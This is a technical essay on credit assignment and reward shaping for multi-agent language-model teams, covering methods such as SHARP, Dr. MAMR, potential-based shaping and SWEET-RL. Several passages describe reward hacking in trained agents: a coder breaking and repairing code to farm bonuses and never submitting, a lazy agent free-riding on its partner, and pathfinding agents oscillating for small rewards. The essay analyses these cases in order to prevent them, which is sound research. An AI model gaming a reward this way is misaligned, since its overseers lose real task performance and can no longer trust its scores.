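A worker's credit in SHARP is a difference reward, because the method removes only one agent at a time, even though the S and H in its name come from "Shapley". Excluding the part for tool calls, two workers that are both essential to a success get 1.8 each. If both find the same fact and either would have been enough, they get 0.9 each, the same as a worker that did nothing. A worker that turns a success into a failure gets −0.9.

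When the grader gives the wrong team reward, a difference reward can penalize the one agent that was right. In one published example, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and the worker correctly reports that no formal parties existed yet. With that report hidden, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican", which evidently matches the answer key. The paper presents this as a case of a harmful worker.

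Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. Accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts, rose from 47.0% to 50.8%. The test set had only 200 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Across four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, the best team trained without individual credit. The paper's headline relative gain of 14.05% is over the average of four multi-agent systems, one of them untrained. The relative gain over MATPO is 5.7%. The shared-reward team did not get the same extra computing time, although SHARP's team used fewer tokens once trained, about 8,300 per question compared with 9,100.

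Even after training with SHARP, only 13.0% of worker calls changed a failure into a success, and 4.4% did the reverse. The other 83% had a credit of exactly zero, which does not distinguish redundant workers from workers on teams that would have failed anyway.

### An agent that stops contributing

An agent becomes lazy only if something besides noise in the reward favours idleness, because noise pushes the agent towards idleness no more often than away from it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses the term *free-riding* for when an agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit under a shared reward, and equates this with the "lazy agent" problem in older multi-agent research.

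One possible reason agents idle is that work carries a penalty. In the main experiments of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each of two agents loses 0.10 for making a query, and the team's success makes up 0.50 of its reward. If we ignore the rewards for individual correctness, which make up the rest, and assume that the team succeeds only if both agents query, then querying raises an agent's expected reward only if its partner queries more than 20% of the time. Both agents idling is therefore an equilibrium, although both would be better off if both queried.

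*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports laziness in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a maths problem. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The trainer gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, based on the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one message at a time from the model and recording how much the probabilities for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the other agent took over the work. The reasoning agent often sent blank messages or just summarized what its partner had said. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give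 trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each rollout's update by its number of turns. Suppose two rollouts start the same way and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets a weight of ½ in the short rollout and ¼ in the long one, so an action that leads to the short success gets twice the reinforcement. Early in training, rollouts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favored them.

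This explanation works for successes but not for failures. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, each turn in a two-turn failure gets twice the penalty of a turn in a four-turn failure, yet they say that the division also penalizes short failures less. The net effect must depend on how often short and long rollouts succeed.

The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. First, it removes the division by the number of turns. Second, it adds a bonus for influence, based on how much less likely the next message becomes when the trainer hides the current one. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, and would penalize influence.) Third, it lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart is rewarded if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The influence and restart terms each have a weight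 of 0.1, compared with 1 for the outcome.

The influence bonus needs no extra rollouts because the trainer reuses existing ones, averaging the scores of messages that mean nearly the same thing. The extra computation comes from running the model over existing text. Zhang and colleagues call the measure "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't measure whether a message improved the final result. A tester that persuaded the coder to delete a working function would score high on influence, and only the outcome term would count against it.

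| System | Average over seven maths benchmarks, 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, outcome reward | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| ReMA, shared outcome reward | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller model that each lacked one part of the remedy. On four of the benchmarks, the full system averaged 50.0, compared with 45.0 with the division put back, 43.6 without the influence bonus, 47.2 without restarts and 41.0 for ReMA. This is better evidence for individual credit than CCPO or SHARP provides, because the gains are larger and the ablations measure the effect of each part. However, the full system learned to restart by training on demonstrations prepared with the help of GPT-4o, so not all of its lead over ReMA comes from rewards. All of these experiments used maths problems with a single correct answer, which are very different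 from a project with a client.

### Whether a score for each action is enough

Zhang and colleagues' results support the view that the problem specific to teams is assigning credit among agents, rather than sparsity in time. A single agent also waits until the end of a long job for its reward. In their experiments, the single agent and the ReMA team both learned from final answers alone, yet the team did worse, so sparsity cannot explain the gap.

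Not every team appears to need individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents that all train on one collective advantage and learn their roles and hierarchy without any individual credit. It also cites earlier work in which agents trained on team rewards alone did as well in StarCraft as agents trained with more elaborate credit methods, and it points to agents that learned to divide up the work in hide-and-seek. A team reward is noisy but right on average, so it can work well when a trainer can run enough rollouts to average out the noise. That is usually feasible in simulated games, but not in professional projects that cost $50 per attempt. ReMA's trouble came partly from a faulty formula, which a trainer can fix without assigning individual credit.

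A stronger reply is that a good score for each action would solve both problems at once. In a team that takes turns, each turn belongs to one agent, so the +0.3 advantage of the tester's empty-list test identifies both the useful turn and the useful agent. A message that changes nothing has an advantage of zero, however well the coder does later. A trainer with the true advantages would not need a separate method for dividing credit among agents.

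*The Trace Is the State* (2026) takes this approach with a method called C3. It returns to a point in a rollout, continues the job from there and compares the final results, so it needs no reward before the end. It also avoids removing an agent altogether, which would put its partners in a situation they would not normally meet. But running the continuations takes a lot of compute. For a 15-turn job, trying four messages at every turn and playing each one to the end would take 480 turns, 32 times as many as a single rollout. If every continuation failed, comparing them would still provide no training signal.

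*COSAC* (2026) estimates each agent's contribution from existing rollouts, without new rewards. However, an agent's contribution may depend on what its partner does. Suppose two coding agents working in parallel must each pick one of two names for a shared function, and the code runs only if the names match. If both pick at random, each name succeeds half the time, so a model that adds up separate contributions gives both names the same score. *COSAC* tests this problem with a game based on XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, to see whether scoring pairs of agents captures what separate scores miss.

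Taking turns removes the difficulty of simultaneous choices, but the score still has to measure each agent's contribution. In the opening example, the grader could run the program after every turn and reward each agent only for the change in the pass rate during its own turn. The tester would then get nothing for empty messages, but it would also get nothing for an excellent test, because writing a test does not change the program. The pass rate would rise only when the coder fixed the bug, so the coder would get all the credit. To reward the tester fairly, the score would have to account for what the coder is likely to do with the test.

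## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewarding the coder and the tester for each change in the pass rate is a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding extra reward to the original to make learning easier. The extra reward can make a different policy the best one. Suppose the programming problem comes with ten visible tests, separate from the hidden ones. The trainer gives the team 0.3 each time the coder repairs a function that three of the visible tests check, but subtracts nothing when the coder breaks it. The coder can then break the function, repair it and collect 0.3 every two turns. Four rounds of this give the team 1.2, more than the 1 it gets for passing the hidden tests.

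If the job has no turn limit, the best policy under these rewards never submits the program. Discounting doesn't fix this, because with $\gamma = 0.95$, endlessly breaking and repairing the function is still worth about 2.9. With a turn limit, the best policy repeats this loop until the last moment and then submits, so its success rate looks fine even though it wastes most of its turns.

The obvious fix is to give a reward of −0.3 for breaking the function, so that the loop's total reward is −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. A 1999 theorem generalizes this fix.

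### The theorem and its proof

Let the *state* $s$ be everything that bears on how the job will go from here, including the files and the conversation so far. A *potential* $\Phi(s)$ is a score that the trainer gives each state, such as the share of visible tests that the current program passes. *Potential-based shaping* adds the discounted change in this score to the reward for each turn:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

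Here $s$ is the state before the turn and $s'$ is the state after it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that, under a few conditions, this addition leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged, however good or bad the potential is.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a whole rollout of $H$ turns:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

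The potential of every state along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Both copies have the same weight, so they cancel, and only the first and last potentials remain. If the last one is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no influence over the starting state, so the shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The best policies therefore stay the best, and so does the ranking of all the others. (For a job that never ends, the last term vanishes if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.)

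In the following rollout, the potential is the share of visible tests passed, and $\gamma = 1$. The team starts from an empty file, which passes none of these tests.

| Turn | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| The coder writes a draft | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| The tester reports a bug | 0.4 | 0 |
| The coder's fix breaks something else | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| The tester points out the damage | 0.1 | 0 |
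| The coder repairs both faults | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| The coder submits the program | 0, because the job is over | −0.9 |

The shaping rewards add up to zero. The last turn also receives the outcome reward, so it gets +0.1 if the hidden tests pass and −0.9 if they don't. In total, the team still earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, but the coder is rewarded for its good repair immediately.

### Where the guarantee fails

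The final deduction of 0.9 looks harsh, and a trainer might want to leave it out. Suppose the team can choose between two plans. The safe plan always ends with a program that passes 70% of the visible tests and never passes the hidden ones. The ambitious plan succeeds completely 30% of the time and otherwise ends with a program that passes no tests.

| Plan | Original reward | Shaped, with the final charge | Shaped, without it |
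|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ambitious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Without the final charge, a success is worth 2 (1 for the outcome and 1 for the visible tests), so the ambitious plan earns an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The safe plan earns 0.7, so training favors it even though it never succeeds. Raising the outcome reward to 2 would fix this example by bringing the ambitious plan up to 0.9. But if the ambitious plan succeeded only 1% of the time, the outcome reward would have to exceed 69. Omitting the charge therefore does the most harm when success is rare, which is also when a trainer most wants to add shaping. The potential has to be zero however the rollout ends, including when the team runs out of turns.

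The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the learner. If the learner uses 0.95 but the trainer adds the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the team receives the correct shaping reward plus $0.05\,\Phi(s')$, a small extra reward on every turn for being in a good state. Suppose a team's program passes 90% of the visible tests and has an even chance of passing the hidden ones. Submitting it is worth 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Under correct shaping, polishing the program forever without changing its score yields −0.045 per turn, a discounted total of −0.9, so the team should submit. With the plain difference, polishing forever yields 0, so the team gets more reward by never submitting.

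Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) knowingly broke this condition in three of the four sets of experiments in *SAT-MARL*, which trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. In those three sets, the shaping used a discount factor of 1.0 and the learner used 0.95. The researchers judged the practical effect negligible because the fourth set, in which the two factors matched, also went well. But the fourth set used a different number of agents and added an emergency stop signal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the discount.

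Another problem with the factory experiments is that Ritz and colleagues dropped the original reward and rewarded agents only for changes in the potential. In the fourth set, they also moved the agents to a state of zero potential at the end, as the theorem requires. By the telescoping sum, every policy should then receive the same total reward. Under the theorem, shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, but here there was no original reward. The agents did learn useful behavior, but the theorem cannot explain why.

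The cancellation also requires a state to have the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived, so the potential may depend on the state but not on the agent's next action. An AI judge could easily break this rule by rating a draft 0.8 just after the coder revises it, but 0.6 when the trainer asks about the same draft a turn later. Each pointless revision would then earn 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The trainer can prevent this by storing the first rating and using it both times. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can even change over time, provided that the trainer subtracts the same number it added.

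Satisfying all the conditions does not correct a mis-specified original reward, such as one based on hidden tests that omit the empty list.

### Several agents

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the natural thing to preserve is the set of Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping does this. Each agent $i$ may have a potential of its own:

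$$F_i(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

The single-agent argument applies almost unchanged to two agents. If the tester's policy is fixed, the coder faces an ordinary one-agent problem, and shaping shifts its return by $-\Phi_{\text{coder}}(s_0)$ whatever policy it follows. A policy change that raises the coder's return by 0.1 under the original rewards therefore also raises it by 0.1 under the shaped ones. The same is true for the tester. So if neither agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy under the original rewards, neither can under the shaped rewards, and vice versa.

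Devlin and Kudenko published a similar proof in 2011, while the paper by Lu and colleagues was under review. They showed only that potential-based shaping is sufficient to preserve the equilibria. Lu and colleagues also showed that it is necessary, meaning that any other kind of shaping changes the equilibria of some game.

Their counterexample gives one agent a direct route to the end and a detour. Suppose shaping pays 0.3 more for the detour, as the repair bonus does when the coder breaks and repairs a function before submitting. Suppose also that the original reward is 0.15 higher for submitting directly, perhaps because the client wants the program early. After shaping, the detour is better by 0.15. The same construction works for any surplus if the original reward favors the direct route by half that surplus. If early submission were worth 0.5 more, though, the bonus for a single detour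 would be too small to change the agent's choice.

Separate potentials are useful for a team of language models because the trainer could score the coder's states by the pass rate and the tester's by how much of the program the tests exercise, without creating new equilibria. Neither agent has to know its potential or see everything the potential depends on. Since only the trainer computes the potentials, they could even depend on the hidden tests.

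By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* where each query reduces an agent's reward by 0.10, both agents idling is an equilibrium, and no potential can remove it. In a game with a single move, such as the Northeastern group's choice between A and B, potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from an agent's reward whichever choice it makes, so it can't damage the best equilibrium or help the agents find it.

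### Which equilibrium the team reaches

If a game has several equilibria, the theorem does not predict which one the agents will learn. A potential that rewards early progress towards one of them may lead the agents to it before they have explored the others.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of potential can matter a lot in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained all eleven players of a simulated football team against a scripted opponent. The original reward was only for goals, a match lasted up to 3,000 steps, and training took about 28 million steps. To compute the potential, they drew the state of the match as a picture and used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how well the picture fitted a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". They set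 the potential to zero at the end of the match and used the learner's discount factor.

Four teams, each trained with a sentence about attack, defence, dribbling or formation, developed different styles. The attacking team took many shots, and the dribbling team completed many passes. In the full method, a second model watched replays and chose a new sentence every 50 rounds of training, which produced a more balanced team.

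Ma and colleagues claim that their shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and also makes the players behave more like human footballers. Both claims can be true only if several styles of play win equally often, or if training stops before the players reach the best policy. Potential-based shaping cannot make a fully trained team prefer a tidy formation to a higher score, so a trainer who wants tidy formations for their own sake has to include them in the original reward.

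On the easier version of the task, teams without the picture-based potential learned faster but ended with lower win rates. On the harder version, the ordinary teams stopped improving after about 15 million steps. Typically one player ran at the goal with the ball while the rest wandered to the edge of the pitch. A team with a different potential, based on how dangerous each field position had been at the 2018 World Cup, also stopped improving. The picture-based potential clearly raised the win rate. All these teams had the same best policies available, so the potentials must have affected which policies they found.

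### How much shaping can speed up learning

The ideal potential is the value of the state, meaning the expected reward still to come if everyone plays well. Lu and colleagues show that with this potential, the reward for a single turn, including the shaping, already reflects all its later consequences, so an agent can choose well by looking only one turn ahead. If the potential is the chance of success, the tester's empty-list test earns +0.3 immediately, as it does with a good critic. If the potential is the share of visible tests passed, it earns nothing immediately. A trainer who knew the value of every state would already have solved the problem, so in practice trainers aim for a rough approximation.

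How much a good potential helps depends on the training algorithm, and group-relative training can cancel its effect completely. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each total reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Suppose the team starts from a draft that passes 20% of the visible tests, and one of four rollouts succeeds. Shaping changes the total rewards from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, but after subtracting the mean they are still 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If all four rollouts fail, each gets −0.2 and the group produces no update, even if one of the programs passed nine out of ten visible tests.

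Skipping the final deduction would give the four failures different scores, which the trainer could learn from. But the team would then be learning partly to pass visible tests, and it might come to prefer the safe plan that never succeeds.

Scoring each turn by the reward still to come helps only a little. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaped return from turn $t$ is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The potential $\Phi(s_t)$ doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. If every rollout fails, a good turn and a useless one from the same state get the same score, $-\Phi(s_t)$.

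Shaping can do more when the trainer has a critic. A new critic might value every state at zero. The coder's repair in the earlier table then has an estimated advantage of +0.8, so the trainer can reinforce it immediately, even if no rollout has ever succeeded. But if the team keeps failing, the critic will learn to predict the negative shaping reward at the end of the episode and will value each state at $-\Phi(s)$. The estimated advantage of the repair then falls to 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0. Shaping therefore helps only temporarily, and the team has to start succeeding before the advantage disappears.

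Q-learning learns the value of each action directly. Lu and colleagues cite Wiewiora's 2003 proof that potential-based shaping has the same effect in Q-learning as starting the learner with particular values. The potential therefore serves as an initial estimate, and a poor estimate takes time to correct.

The share of visible tests passed could easily be a bad guess. Suppose the coder has written a program that stores the expected answers to nine of the ten visible tests. Its potential is 0.9, but it is nowhere near a real solution. To make progress, the coder must throw the program away. It then immediately loses 0.9 in reward and may not get that back for several turns. Rewriting the program is still the best policy, but a learner that relies on immediate rewards will take longer to discover it.

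### Experiments with simulated teams

The most direct way to test whether shaping helps is to turn it off after training and score the agents on the original sparse reward. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) does this in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents search for food and have to cooperate to collect it. The paper uses five versions of the game and two learning algorithms. QMIX learns action values and combines them across agents, while MAPPO is a policy-gradient method whose critic uses information from the whole team.

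Some agents trained without shaping. Others trained with one fixed potential, which combined hand-designed measures such as how much of the map the agents had explored and how close they were to food. In the full method, LLM-ALSO, one language model diagnosed what the agents were doing wrong and another proposed new weights for these measures. At two points in training, the system tried the proposals in short runs and adopted one only if it clearly did better than keeping the current weights.

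On the small 8 × 8 grids, every method eventually reached a perfect score, so shaping could only affect the speed of learning. The methods differed more on the larger grids. Each cell below gives the best score reached, followed by the average score over all of training, where 1 is perfect.

| Game and algorithm | No shaping | Fixed potential | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, two agents, QMIX | 0.85, 0.23 | 0.76, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.32 |
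| 10 × 10, two agents, MAPPO | 1.00, 0.84 | 1.00, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.96 |
| 15 × 15, three agents, QMIX | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.04 |
| 15 × 15, three agents, MAPPO | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.84, 0.55 | 0.98, 0.72 |

On the 10 × 10 grid, fixed shaping did worse than no shaping with QMIX but sped up learning with MAPPO, so a potential has to be judged together with the algorithm that will use it. On the 15 × 15 grid, QMIX learned almost nothing with or without shaping. The size of the harm to QMIX on the smaller grid is uncertain, because the fixed potential's score of 0.76 varied by 0.09 between runs, and Wu and colleagues give standard deviations but not the number of runs.

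One QMIX run on the 10 × 10 grid shows how hard it is to choose a potential by reasoning alone. After a million steps, the best proposal scored 0.383 in its trial, against 0.216 for making no change, and the system adopted it. Half a million steps later, the language models proposed six more potentials, all plausible mixtures of sensible measures. Making no change scored 0.765. Five of the proposals scored lower, one of them only 0.570, and the sixth scored just 0.002 higher.

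Finding good potentials this way takes a lot of extra training. In the shorter experiments, the final run lasted 2.05 million steps, and the diagnosis, search and trials could add about 11 million. The agents without shaping didn't get those extra steps, so the results show that a well-chosen potential helps, but not that searching for one is the best use of computing time. Wu and colleagues also don't claim that the theorem's guarantee applies to their method, because its potentials depend on a memory of earlier events as well as the current state of the game.

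Delayed rewards produced similarly mixed results in a pathfinding experiment. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained teams of 8, 16 or 32 agents to reach a series of goals on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles, repeating each experiment ten times. An agent originally earned 0.01 for each step onto a planned path to its goal. Abboud and Gal made this signal less informative by saving up the rewards and delivering them every 20 steps, or every 10 or 30 in some runs.

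They compared no shaping, a potential based on the distance to the goal, and their own method, ARMS, which replaces the reward. ARMS trains a network to give higher total rewards to stretches of behavior that earned more of the original reward. The table gives the total original reward before any delay, for agents trained with IPPO, a version of MAPPO in which each agent has its own value estimates.

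| Agents and delay | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents, 20 steps | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 agents, 10 steps | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 agents, 20 steps | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 agents, 30 steps | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 agents, 20 steps | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The distance potential raised the total by 27% for 8 agents, but the 5% gain for 32 agents was within the noise. With 16 agents, it made no real difference at a delay of 10 steps and added 19% at a delay of 30. This fits the idea that shaping is more useful when the original reward arrives later. The potential was also crude. It counted grid squares to the goal and ignored walls, so an agent lost reward when it had to walk around an obstacle.

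The ARMS agents rarely reached a goal, even though ARMS looks far better in the table. With the low level of exploration used in these runs, Abboud and Gal found that teams of 8 and 16 reached about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. The agents had learned to move back and forth, collecting a small reward about half the time. This is the same problem as the repair loop, except that the flaw was in the original reward, which rewarded each step onto the path and had no penalty for stepping off. With much more exploration, the team of 32 reached about 30 goals per episode. Abboud and Gal report the number of goals only for ARMS, so the distance potential may have produced more or fewer.

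ARMS also has a guarantee, but it is more fragile. Abboud and Gal prove that a new reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks every pair of rollouts in the same order as the original, but their proof assumes that nothing happens by chance. Suppose one plan always earns 0.5, and another earns 1 with a probability of 40% and otherwise 0, so the first plan is better on average. A new reward that turns the 0.5 into 0.2 keeps the three results in the same order, but makes the second plan better. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it shifts the average return of every plan by the same amount. In practice, ARMS also learns only an approximate ranking.

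The factory experiments are more encouraging for dense rewards, though not for the theorem. With four agents, Ritz and colleagues found that a reward of 5 for each completed item, minus a small penalty per step, did not produce stable learning, but a reward of 1 for each of the item's processing tasks did. Adding penalties for collisions and other violations made teams of eight slower to finish their work under all three algorithms they tried.

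A trainer may also use the potential to divide credit among agents. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, asked a language model to compare the situations before and after an agent's move, from that agent's point of view. The model had to assume that its teammates would act as well as possible, so that the agent would not learn to make up for a lazy partner. They trained a small network on these comparisons to score each situation, and rewarded each move by the change in the agent's score.

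They tested the method on three small games, with three runs per method. In one, two agents must press separate switches to open a door. Agents trained with comparisons from GPT-4o learned to do this almost perfectly within 250,000 steps, faster than agents trained on team rewards or handmade individual rewards. In another, five pistons have to push a ball across the screen, and agents trained on the team reward failed to learn this within the 18,000 steps allowed. Lin and colleagues note that two of the competing methods improved much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, so the experiments are better evidence of how quickly agents learn than of how well they eventually perform. In the two games with handmade individual rewards, the reported scores include those rewards, so they do not measure success on the team's task alone.

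Using differences helps when the language model is unreliable. If it gives inconsistent answers about which of two situations is better, the network scores both nearly the same, so the reward falls to near zero instead of pushing the agent in an arbitrary direction. In a test with artificial comparisons that were right 80% of the time, asking for each comparison four times instead of once was enough for the agents to reach the best score in the switch game.

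However, the method departs from the theorem by leaving out the discount factor and by setting an agent's reward to zero whenever the agent stays still. The second change could bring back the repair loop. If the coder waits while the tester damages the program, the coder loses no reward and can then collect one for the repair.

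## Critics that learn to score each turn

Potential-based shaping depends on a good potential, and nobody has a reliable formula for how promising a half-finished program is. A trainer can try to learn the potential by training a critic on finished rollouts and their final rewards. The critic then scores every turn, which makes the reward dense. But the final rewards are still the only reward signal, so any extra information in the scores must come from elsewhere, perhaps from patterns across many rollouts, from what the critic's language model learned in pretraining, or from material that the agents never see.

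In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran experiments at Meta and UC Berkeley that help separate these sources. They trained a critic that could read the correct solution to each task, then trained it again without access to it.

### A programmer with a vague client

The experiments use ColBench, a benchmark that the same researchers built. In its programming tasks, an agent receives a short description of a Python function that leaves out most details, such as how to handle edge cases. It can ask questions of a simulated human, played by Llama-3.1-70B, who sees a reference solution and answers briefly but does not write code. After at most ten rounds, the agent submits a function of up to 50 lines. Its reward is 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

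ColBench also has web design tasks. The simulated human compares a picture of the agent's page with one of the reference page and describes the differences. The final reward is the CLIP similarity between the two pictures.

Agents do much better if they can ask questions. GPT-4o succeeded on 16.2% of the programming tasks when it had to answer immediately and on 40.4% when it could talk to the simulated human first. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 6.9% and 22.4%.

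### Turn scores from pairs of conversations

The training data for the programming tasks consists of 15,000 conversations between the untrained 8B model and the simulated human. To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues take two conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. The critic gives each of the agent's messages a score $A(o_t, a_t, c)$, where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the message and $c$ is the reference solution. Training minimizes

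$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big)$$

where the plus and minus signs mark the better and worse conversations, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. The loss is small when the messages in the better conversation have a much higher total score.

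The critic can't learn from a single pair which message made the difference, because the loss raises the score of every message in the better conversation by the same amount and lowers the score of every message in the worse one. The scores separate only over many pairs. Suppose the agent asks about empty lists in 60% of the better conversations and 30% of the worse ones, but restates the task in 90% of both. Training then raises the question's score twice as often as it lowers it, while the changes to the restatement's score cancel out.

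Zhou and colleagues justify comparing totals by adding up the true advantages of all the turns in a conversation. The values of the intermediate states cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, which leaves the final reward minus the value of the starting state. Both conversations start from the same state, so the one with the higher final reward has the higher total. The proof assumes that a given message always gets the same reply, but a simulated human may answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

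*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) offers a way to account for such luck. It defines a step's contribution as the change in the expected final result, and proves that the contributions add up exactly to the actual result minus the result expected at the start. It then splits each contribution into the effect of the action and the effect of the response. Suppose the coder has a 30% chance of success. Asking a question raises this to 40% on average, but the client happens to give an unusually full answer that raises it to 60%. The turn contributed 0.3, with 0.1 from the coder's question and 0.2 from the lucky answer. A critic trained on a few conversations could easily credit the question with the full 0.3.

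The SWEET-RL critic is itself a copy of the 8B language model. For a message of $L$ tokens, its score is

$$A = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid o_t, a^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid o_t, a^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the critic and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, which stays fixed. A message therefore gets a high score if training has made the critic more likely to write it. This lets the critic use the language model's existing ability to predict text instead of learning from scratch to output a number.

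The second stage trains the agent. For each turn, the current policy generates 16 candidate replies to the conversation so far, and the critic ranks them. The trainer picks one at random from each half of the ranking, then applies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked reply more likely relative to the other. The policy has no access to the reference solution, and this stage needs no new conversations. Because all 16 candidates reply to the same conversation, comparing them also avoids the problem that Zhao and colleagues blamed for the failure of ordinary GRPO in their coder-tester team.

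### Equally dense critics, very different results

The main alternative, multi-turn DPO, trains the policy on pairs of better and worse conversations, without a critic. A simpler method trains the model to imitate its own successful conversations.

| Training method | Success with the 8B model | Success with the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Imitating successes | 28.2% | 31.9% |
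| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 41.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 45.6% |

The critic added 6.0 points for the smaller model, bringing it level with GPT-4o, and 3.8 for the larger one. With 1,000 test tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the 6.0-point gain is probably real and the 3.8-point gain is less certain. Zhou and colleagues do not report error bars or repeated training runs. On 500 web design tasks, SWEET-RL's pages beat GPT-4o's 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for multi-turn DPO.

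These results alone would suggest that dense rewards work. The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the critic at a time, complicate that reading:

| Critic | Scores every turn? | Success with the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full critic | Yes | 40.4% |
| New output layer that returns a number | Yes | 36.2% |
| No critic (multi-turn DPO) | No | 34.4% |
| No access to the reference solution | Yes | 31.2% |
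| No division by message length | Yes | 3.6% |

All four critics give equally dense rewards, yet success rates range from 3.6% to 40.4%. The critic without the reference solution did 3.2 points worse than no critic at all. That gap could be chance, so it doesn't show that the extra scores did harm, but they brought no visible benefit.

Without the reference solution, turn scores might add little to multi-turn DPO. The SWEET-RL critic and standard multi-turn DPO both compare the summed log-probability ratios of two conversations, so without that solution their losses are nearly the same, apart from the division by length. SWEET-RL's first stage then amounts to training a policy on whole conversations, and its second to using that policy to train another copy of the model. Both methods also learn from the same conversations and final rewards.

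The collapse to 3.6% has a different cause. Without the division by length, the trained agent wrote shorter and shorter messages until it was useless. This cancelled the gain from the reference solution and left the agent far worse than before training. Zhou and colleagues do not analyse the mechanism, but summing log-ratios over tokens can easily produce this result. Suppose a useful question has 100 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.02, and a curt reply has 10 tokens with an average of −0.05. The question has the better average but the worse total, −2 against −0.5, so a critic that uses the total scores the curt reply higher.

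A critic also needs enough data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL reached 27.6% and multi-turn DPO 30.6%, a difference that could again be due to chance. With 9,000, SWEET-RL was far ahead, at 41.6% to 30.9%. Increasing the data from 9,000 to 15,000 conversations didn't improve SWEET-RL further, but it raised multi-turn DPO to 34.4%.

A critic needs more than access to the reference solution. In a separate test, the untrained 8B model wrote several candidates for each turn, and different scorers chose which one to send. The SWEET-RL critic raised the success rate to 44.3%. Two other scorers also had access to the reference solution but helped much less. One was a prompted 8B model, and message length and format easily skewed its scores. The other was a conventional critic trained to predict the chance of success. In one published example, early in a conversation, this critic predicted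 a 97% chance of success after a confusing question and 78% after a useful one about whether a list should contain duplicates. The SWEET-RL critic scored the useful question higher.

A real agent couldn't use the 44.3% method, because the critic needs the answer to choose messages. But the trained policy reached 40.4% without access to the answers, so it evidently learned something general from the critic about how to conduct these conversations.

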